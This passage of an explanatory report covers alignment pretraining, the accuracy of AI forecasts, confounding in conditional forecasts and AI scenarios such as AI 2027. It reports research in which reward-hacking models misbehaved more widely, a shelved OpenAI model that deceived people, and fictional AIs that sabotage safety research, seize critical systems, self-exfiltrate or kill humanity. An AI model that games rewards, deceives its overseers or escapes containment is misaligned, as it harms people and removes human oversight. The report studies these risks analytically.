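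Rewards and text can also jointly shape a model's behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat for rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used extra documents to break the association between cheating and being bad. The rewards taught the models to cheat, but associations learned from text seem to have led from cheating to the wider misbehaviour. Removing every story about evil AI would not stop a model from cheating if its training rewarded cheating.

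### Filtering, adding good examples or publishing less

Filtering helped in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but much less than adding good examples. Doing both led to 7% misaligned answers after post-training, only slightly better than the 9% from adding examples alone. Filtering also removes useful knowledge. The researchers suspect that their filtered model knew little about why an AI might deceive people, and so had never learned to reject the idea. They still see a case for filtering out some technical material that could help a model avoid detection, such as details of how developers monitor its reasoning.

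Good examples are easier to add because developers can do it near the end of pretraining. In the experiment, adding them lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the worry that more capable models will recognise the documents as fabricated and distrust the people who made them. In a reply on LessWrong, a defender of the method suggests telling the model that the documents are synthetic, and cites research in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference. That finding may not hold for future models.

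Publishing less would probably do the least to change models. A scenario of 100,000 tokens would be one five-millionth of the web text in the experiment, and Tice and colleagues added the equivalent of 50,000 such scenarios. A famous scenario would make up more of the training data than this, because other people copy, summarise and argue about it. Small amounts of text could also matter more than their share of the data suggests, because it is unclear whether the effect depends on that share or on the number of documents. But as Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* points out, so many stories and discussions of rogue AI already exist that companies will have to do most of the work of dealing with them.

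Withholding warnings could also seriously harm people. Officials and voters cannot respond to a danger they haven't been told about, and outside researchers cannot check the claim or look for a solution. Secrecy could even make models harder to improve, because the good examples in the experiment often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, in situations taken from published work on AI safety. A company can leave a warning out of its training data while people continue to read it, so the risk to models is a poor reason to keep a warning from the public. The case for secrecy is stronger for instructions on evading a particular security system, which most readers do not need.

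### What small models cannot show

Tice and colleagues tested their models by having them choose between two written answers, which is very different from carrying out a long task with access to tools. The models were too small for such tasks, and their post-training left out the reasoning training that frontier companies now use. The later tests on larger models fill some of these gaps, but they added documents to models that had already gone through pretraining, so they cannot show how a frontier model would behave if its developers had removed frightening text about AI from the start.

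The effect could be either stronger or weaker in larger models. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that pretraining has more influence on larger models. But companies have been devoting a larger share of their computing power to training with rewards, which the AI Futures Project expects to reduce that influence. Larger models are also harder to test. OpenAI warns that documents about misalignment might make a model better at recognising safety tests without making it behave better elsewhere.

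According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has suggested that the problem could become much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman. Models can learn about chatbots from many accounts of real, mostly harmless ones, but everything written about superintelligence so far is speculation, and much of it describes bad outcomes. Experiments on small models cannot test this concern, because those models have no reason to identify with a superintelligence.

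## How accurate AI forecasts have been, and how to judge them after people respond

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI takeover by 2030 yet. The record consists of old predictions about when human-level AI would arrive and newer forecasts of test results and revenue, which can be checked within a few years. Most of the newer forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

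Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. These dates often differed by fifty years. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but late enough that nobody can check the date for most of their career. The data did not support the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

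Armstrong and Sotala (2012) is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how people reached their predictions, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others counted as both experts and non-experts. Both researchers agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, people working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the groups do seem to differ.

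By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. This doesn't show how often the rest will fail, because only predictions with early dates could have failed by then. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI timelines, suggests that published predictions may also lean early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

Surveys avoid the publication problem, and at least one did well for a time. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023 and judged their overall view of progress "just right".

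### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting ordinary world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on four tests of AI.

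| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The four errors are not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results, and anyone who failed to foresee those advances would have done badly on every question.

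The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

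### The expert panel's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey about AI that the institute began in 2025. Its respondents are computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, checked some of its forecasts in October 2026. The table gives results from his *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

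| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
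| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some panellists expected faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

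The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours. AI had already made more than four-fifths of the expected gain, according to figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

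Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Earlier that summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave this only a 5% chance of happening in 2026 (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

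Todd chose which forecasts to check and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so another reviewer might have chosen a less one-sided set. But Todd also reports forecasts that overestimated the speed of progress. Advances that AI company leaders promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Progress has also been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, at about 75% of the scenario's pace according to its authors' July 2026 estimate. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

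### Tests and ordinary work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts have greatly overestimated AI. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. Extrapolating from test scores, Naam calculated that the best model on 1 September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, about 12 minutes. When Naam compared test-based and real-work figures for the same model, the ratio fell to 33.

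Part of the gap may come from how people measured it. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower any model's success rate. The best models may also have been at Anthropic, which had not published similar figures. An 80% success rate is a demanding standard, so a model that falls short of it on 15-minute tasks may still complete some tasks that would take a person days. But these factors probably don't explain all of a 33-fold gap.

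Todd and Naam could both be right. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and some overestimated how much of that improvement would carry over to ordinary work, where instructions are vague and there is no answer key. So a forecaster's record can look good or bad depending on which of these outcomes a reviewer checks.

### Who changed their minds in 2026

The expert panel answered one question, about how much AI would affect society by 2040, in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. On the rating scale, 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their ratings by no more than one point.

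In the spring survey, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', although they had been the more sceptical group in 2022. Both groups answered before the mathematical results of that autumn.

Those results helped change the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

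Ege Erdil still expected a longer wait, giving 2040 as his median date for full automation in the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published two weeks later. Full automation is a harder target than matching the best experts, so part of the gap between Patel and Erdil comes from their different definitions. The rest may depend on how well AI's progress in mathematics predicts its progress in other work. A computer can check a proof in a way that it cannot check a business plan or a surgical operation, so AI may improve faster at mathematics than at most jobs. Patel's inference is good if AI research resembles mathematics in this respect.

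Todd revised the forecasts for more technical reasons. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts wrongly assumed that it would partly return to its old pace. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and a similar advance later may take it from 10% to 20% rather than to 12%.

The lack of large economic effects changed few people's minds about when AGI would arrive, and gave them little reason to reconsider. People who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late had both predicted normal employment figures for 2026, so those figures did not favour either view.

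Forecasters who repeatedly revise in the same direction should ask whether they are revising enough. If they expect next year's news to make them move their forecast date earlier again, they already have a reason to move it earlier now. A run of such revisions suggests that they have been giving new evidence too little weight, although it does not prove that the next revision will go the same way.

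### Why success on short questions may not carry over

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little help in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust.

Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts do well when a task repeats and they soon find out whether they were right, and badly when the task is unique and feedback is slow. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions about elections and interest rates and correct bad habits along the way, but nobody has had that practice with superintelligence.

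Some habits that earn good scores on ordinary questions could be harmful in forecasts of AI risk. Most dramatic events that people ask about do not happen by the deadline, so a forecaster can do well by assuming that little will change. This is partly why the no-change rule performed well in the tournament. But the rule is certain to miss an unprecedented event, and even a thousand correct forecasts of ordinary weeks would not reveal this flaw.

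Large collections of resolved forecasts have the same limitation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

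AI forecasters now do well on ordinary questions too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. But Good Judgment points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, another test of AI forecasters, are mostly short-term and on subjects with plenty of data. Good Judgment has a reason to stress this because it sells human forecasts, but Alexander also describes AI progress as a subject on which usually reliable methods keep failing.

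Waiting for more evidence helps, but slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The chance of five years without one is 95% (0.99⁵) under the first forecast and 59% (0.90⁵) under the second, so five such years would favour the first forecast by only 1.6 to 1.

### Errors that forecasters share

The median forecast did better than most individuals in the tournament because some people guessed too high and others too low, and some of these mistakes cancelled out. Taking the median does not correct a mistake that everybody makes. If all the participants in 2022 read the same papers and concluded that language models would improve slowly, asking more people who had read those papers would not have helped.

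If all forecasters' errors are equally large and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average of 100 forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Adding a million more forecasters would hardly make it more accurate.

AI forecasters can share errors by copying the same source. On some ForecastBench questions, they see the current prediction market price, which reflects traders' estimate of the probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. A forecaster that repeats the price will look accurate but add no information. Larger groups can also do worse than smaller ones. In Wilson's comparison, a team of 274 AI programs scored far below the team of the ten best, presumably because the larger team included many weak programs.

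Surveys, forecasting websites and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues count this agreement as stronger evidence. But people who answer surveys read the models, and people on the websites read both the surveys and the models, so the three could agree partly because they repeat the same argument. Forecasters and people at AI companies also share social circles. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and to include historians of technology, cognitive scientists and others with different assumptions. Even if these people are less accurate individually, they may improve the average forecast because they make different mistakes.

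### The year 2000 bug

When people respond to a warning and no disaster follows, critics and supporters may disagree about whether the warning was a false alarm or a success. The outcome gives them little evidence either way. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be real or false. If it is real, the risk of disaster is 30% without precautions and 3% with them, and if it is false, the risk is 1% either way. If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the probability that the warning was real falls only from 50% to 49%. It would fall to 41% if they ignored the warning and no disaster followed.

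The best-known case is the year 2000 computer bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on checking and repairing their systems. On 1 January 2000 the power stayed on and planes kept flying, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

The Y2K bug was real. One fault that people missed made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had also found and corrected many errors in payment and payroll systems that would otherwise certainly have failed. It is much less certain how far those failures would have spread.

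There is also good evidence that some of the Y2K spending was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. About 1.5 million small American businesses did nothing to prepare, yet the US Small Business Administration received only about the usual number of calls about computer trouble on the first working day of 2000. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

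This comparison makes the warning look somewhat worse than it should. Countries that spent little still benefited when international software suppliers repaired their products. The organisations that prepared most, such as banks, also tended to have the most old software, so they would probably have had more trouble than a small shop if neither had prepared. And some of the $300 billion paid for new computers that companies would soon have bought anyway. It is more useful to judge each precaution separately, because repairing a bank's payment system was probably worthwhile even if replacing a school's working computers was not.

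### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

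Nobody will observe what the public release would have led to. The model might have broken into companies' systems, or it might merely have annoyed customers by hiding its mistakes. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but a safe release of one model is weak evidence about a different one.

Outsiders with access to the shelved model could still learn from it by repeating the tests, seeing whether the same behaviour appears in realistic work, and checking how often models with similar results have caused trouble after release. They could also ask whether OpenAI set its standard before it saw the results. If it did, others can judge the decision on the information available at the time, whatever would have happened later. They should also consider what customers lost by going without whatever the model would have done well.

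### How a useful treaty can look harmful

Conditional forecasts can show whether people disagree about the danger or only about how governments will respond. But even two correct ones, such as the risk with a treaty and the risk without it, can give the wrong impression of what the treaty does. Suppose governments consider a treaty on a dangerous technology in 1,000 cases, and the danger is high in half of them and low in the rest. Alarmed governments are more likely to sign, so they sign in 80% of the high-danger cases and 20% of the low-danger ones. The treaty always halves the risk, from 40% to 20% when danger is high and from 2% to 1% when it is low. Yet the average risk is 16.2% in cases with a treaty and 9.6% in cases without one, because governments sign mostly when danger is high.

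| Danger | Treaty: cases | Treaty: cases with harm | No treaty: cases | No treaty: cases with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Low | 100 | 1 (1%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 81 (16.2%) | 500 | 48 (9.6%) |

Harm follows 16.2% of the treaties and 9.6% of the cases without one. These figures would be perfectly accurate forecasts from someone who knew nothing about the level of danger, but a minister who took them as advice would reject a treaty that halves the risk.

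The figures mislead because danger affects both whether governments sign and whether harm follows. Statisticians call this *confounding*. To find the treaty's effect, we have to compare cases with the same level of danger and then weight the levels by how common they are:

Risk if every government signs: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%

Risk if no government signs: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%

This works only if people can measure the danger accurately. Suppose inspectors judge it before each decision and are right 80% of the time. If researchers compare cases with the same inspection result and weight them as before, they get a risk of 14.7% with the treaty and 12.6% without it. The treaty still appears to do harm, because in many of the cases that inspectors labelled "low" the danger was really high, and governments signed in most of those.

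Assigning treaties at random would solve the problem, but no government would agree to this. Researchers can sometimes use an accident that affects whether a treaty passes but is unrelated to the danger, such as a legislator missing the deciding vote because of illness. Small trials of a rule in different places at different times could also help. An AI treaty would probably be a single worldwide event, so researchers would have to estimate its effect from evidence about its parts, such as whether inspections find hidden computing centres.

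Changing the question can reduce confounding. An official can ask for the risk if the treaty passes by one vote and the risk if it fails by one vote, instead of the risk "if the treaty is signed". The two situations are nearly identical apart from the treaty, so its passing is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

Alexander reports another approach, in which AI programs make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team. Researchers can then compare the forecasts for cases that differ only in the treaty. The factors must include everything important that affects both the treaty and the harm, but they should leave out the treaty's own effects. If a treaty reduces harm by improving inspections, for example, comparing only cases with equally good inspections would hide that benefit.

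Such forecasts are hard to check in the real world, so researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. About a year earlier, the institute tested AI programs on conditional questions, and the programs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A program that cannot separate cause from coincidence in the game should not advise ministers, though even one that does well in it might forecast the effects of a real treaty poorly.

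### Recording and scoring a forecast

A forecast that people may act on needs a fuller record than a bet on an election. The table shows an example with invented numbers.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI model copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, without permission |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027, midnight UTC |
| Who decides whether it happened | A named government testing institute, in a published report |
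| Forecast if no new containment law takes effect by 30 June 2027 | 12% |
| Forecast if such a law does take effect by then | 5% |
| Chance that the law takes effect by then | 40% |
| Date of the forecast and main evidence | 5 December 2026; break-ins during tests that year |

These numbers give an overall forecast of 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 5%, or 9.2%. If publishing the forecast could affect the law, the forecaster should allow for this in the 40%, so that the overall figure is still right after people have read it (a fixed point). Readers should not take the difference between 12% and 5% as the law's effect unless the forecaster says it is, for the reason shown in the treaty example.

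Forecasts are of little use if the question is too vague to have a clear answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instructs the AI that writes its forecasting questions to give the exact conditions, a date and a source that will settle the answer. Writing clear questions is difficult even with professional help. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could use only the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously.

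Reports of a forecast should include the original question alongside the number. One survey question asked the expert panel what share of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panel's report first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that 30% of panellists would choose "rapid" could answer 30% while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute later corrected the wording.

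Forecasters should publish before the outcome is known and keep every forecast on record, including the wrong ones. They should also date each revision, so that someone who gives an event a 5% chance a year ahead and raises it to 95% the day before gets credit for only one day of foresight. Testing an AI forecaster on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests.

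Scores mean little on their own, so a reviewer should compare them with the scores of simple rules such as "no change" and "the trend continues", which did very well in the tournament. The reviewer should also count questions that depend on the same development as a group. Otherwise, one lucky guess about language models could look like four successes.

Only one of the conditional forecasts in the table can be scored. If the law takes effect and no model escapes, the 5% forecast gets a squared error of 0.0025, which is very good. The 12% forecast gets no score, and a year without an escape is almost no evidence about it. To judge it, reviewers would need evidence from places or companies that the law did not cover, or from tests of what the models do when containment is weak. Without such evidence, they should leave the 12% forecast unscored, even if its author wants credit for preventing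 an escape.

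## How AI scenarios are built and used

A government preparing for advanced AI has to consider both the probability of single events and how several developments might combine, such as powerful free models, widespread job losses and a trade war. Planners have written scenarios for this purpose since the 1950s. In two prominent AI examples, the UK government published five short scenarios without probabilities, while the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a single story with dated events and two endings.

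### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn studied nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s, when many people thought nuclear war too terrible to plan for in detail. He wrote out step by step how such a war might start, spread and end. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that scenarios were useful for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision points". Readers could look for the moments when somebody might choose differently.

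The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. In 1972 most of its managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Pierre Wack's planning team found that they would be right only if three unlikely things happened together, which Wack called miracles. One was that exporting countries would keep pumping as much as their customers wanted, even if they had no use for the extra money. In other scenarios the exporters restricted supply and the price jumped. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled.

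Admirers often credit the scenarios with Shell's later success, but nobody can test this by comparing Shell with an identical company that had no scenarios. In two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack admitted that the 1972 scenarios had interested managers but failed to change behaviour in much of the company. Shell also made expensive mistakes in those years, such as its 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business whose customers soon cancelled their orders.

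Governments later adopted the method. Singapore set up a scenario planning office under its prime minister in 1995, and the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, publishes a toolkit for officials who want to write scenarios.

### How the UK government got from 32 futures to five

The UK's Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023, for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. It consulted more than 70 experts. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents the scenarios, and the 2026 edition explains how the team chose them.

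The team began with five *critical uncertainties*, very important factors that nobody can predict well: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. For each one, the team described two plausible extremes for 2030. Choosing one extreme for each uncertainty gives 32 possible futures.

Many of these futures made little sense, so the team compared all 40 pairs of extremes from different uncertainties and removed the futures containing pairs that could not plausibly occur together. For instance, if experts decided that very limited AI could not also be in use almost everywhere, that would remove 8 of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

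This process left 13 futures. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely. Writers turned the five into stories and scored each from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", for example, scored 5 for capability and use but only 1 for access, because a few companies controlled the best systems. "AI Disappoints" scored 1 for capability.

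### The June 2026 revision

By 2026 AI had improved so much that the Government Office for Science rewrote all its AI scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has six uncertainties because it separates the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. For example, a company can use AI everywhere and keep its staff, or use it in one department and close that department. The table summarises the five new scenarios.

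| Future | AI's abilities in 2030 | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, small economic gains, few job losses outside certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best; many countries compete; attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom; people still supervise most work; allies agree on safety standards |
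| Transformation Economy | The same | AI replaces a large share of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China neglect safety in an arms race; AIs with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The office deliberately left a largely favourable future out of the 2023 set because most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action. It added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities better.

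All five futures assume that the UK government introduces no new AI policy. If a story already contained a strict licensing law, officials could not use it to find out what happens without one. The 2023 edition calls it "implausible" to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030. The futures are therefore like forecasts that depend on a condition almost nobody expects to hold.

The office also declined to estimate how likely each future is, arguing that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Probabilities would be hard to interpret anyway, because the futures overlap. The world could resemble Slow Burn until 2028 and Take-Off after that, so the probabilities of the five futures would not need to add up to 100%.

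Scenarios written this way can quickly become outdated. In Slow Burn, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 already make that look doubtful, at least for mathematics.

### How five people wrote *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on *AI 2027* full-time, and Romeo Dean helped with the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

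In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. OpenBrain's AIs improve their successors so quickly that the company has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

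Lifland explained the two endings in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The authors thought the race ending was more likely, but wanted to show what success might require and to avoid seeming certain of disaster. They also tried to write an ending in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but could not make its international politics realistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms praised the scenario but wrote that its slowdown ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland largely agreed that people get luckier in that ending than they should. Writing out the hopeful story showed how much had to go right, as in Wack's technique.

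Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* to give other people something concrete to disagree with, and thought a story would reach more readers than an abstract argument. They denied seeking a self-fulfilling effect, but they did hope to influence at least one decision. In the story, a company called OpenBrain lets its AIs reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that real researchers considering neuralese would remember it as the choice that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. If that memory led researchers to reject neuralese, the story would be partly self-defeating.

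### Readers in government and the fear of a self-fulfilling story

Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and its members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The best-known reader in government is Vice President JD Vance, who discussed the scenario with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

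The researcher Saffron Huang feared that such a widely read story would make its outcome feel inevitable. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that the authors should have shown readers where they could change events and published policy recommendations alongside the story. By her account, Kokotajlo replied that the authors did not expect to influence the outcome much, and that recommendations would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. The recommendations came out more than a year later, as *AI 2040*.

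Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and Vance's interview suggests she was right about the story's reach. The interview is weaker evidence of the story's effect. Vance took the danger seriously enough to discuss a pause, but he answered in terms of competition with China, which had dominated American policy for years before *AI 2027* appeared. Readers could conclude from the story either that the race must stop or that America must win it.

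### Criticisms of the story and its models

Harms doubted that one American company would have a clear lead. The authors replied that most industries have a leader, and that even a few months' head start would matter greatly once AI was improving itself. But when Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario in February 2026, they found the top American companies within about two months of one another, whereas they had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind.

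Steve Newman criticised the speed of the story's final stage. The story estimates that people working without AI researchers would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and it has AI do that work in roughly one year. Newman pointed out that a single slow step could prevent this. If AI could not speed up 1% of the work, that part alone would still take a year. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that AIs better than every human researcher would have no trouble with tasks that are hard to automate, so the serious limit is computing power for experiments. Choosing experiments better might get around much of that limit, though nobody knows how much.

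Peter Johnson found a more basic fault in one of the forecasting models behind the story. It predicted AGI within a few years almost regardless of AI's starting abilities, even if they were extremely low. The authors admitted that they had programmed this trend hastily and crudely, and said they had relied more on a second model. Lifland later credited Johnson and another critic, who writes as titotal, with finding real problems, but disagreed with titotal's view that such exercises have little value.

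Another reader wrote an alternative to *AI 2027* in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI into the next decade. The scenario's authors agreed that this could happen, but they had left such shocks out because each was less likely than not. However, if three independent shocks each had a 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A scenario that always takes the most likely next step can therefore contain too few surprises, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more.

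### How the authors' dates changed

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The table shows his later forecasts. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so capable that a company with it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

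| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates first moved later partly because of a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Longterm Wiki notes that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* exaggerated the change by comparing the authors' old most likely year with their new median.

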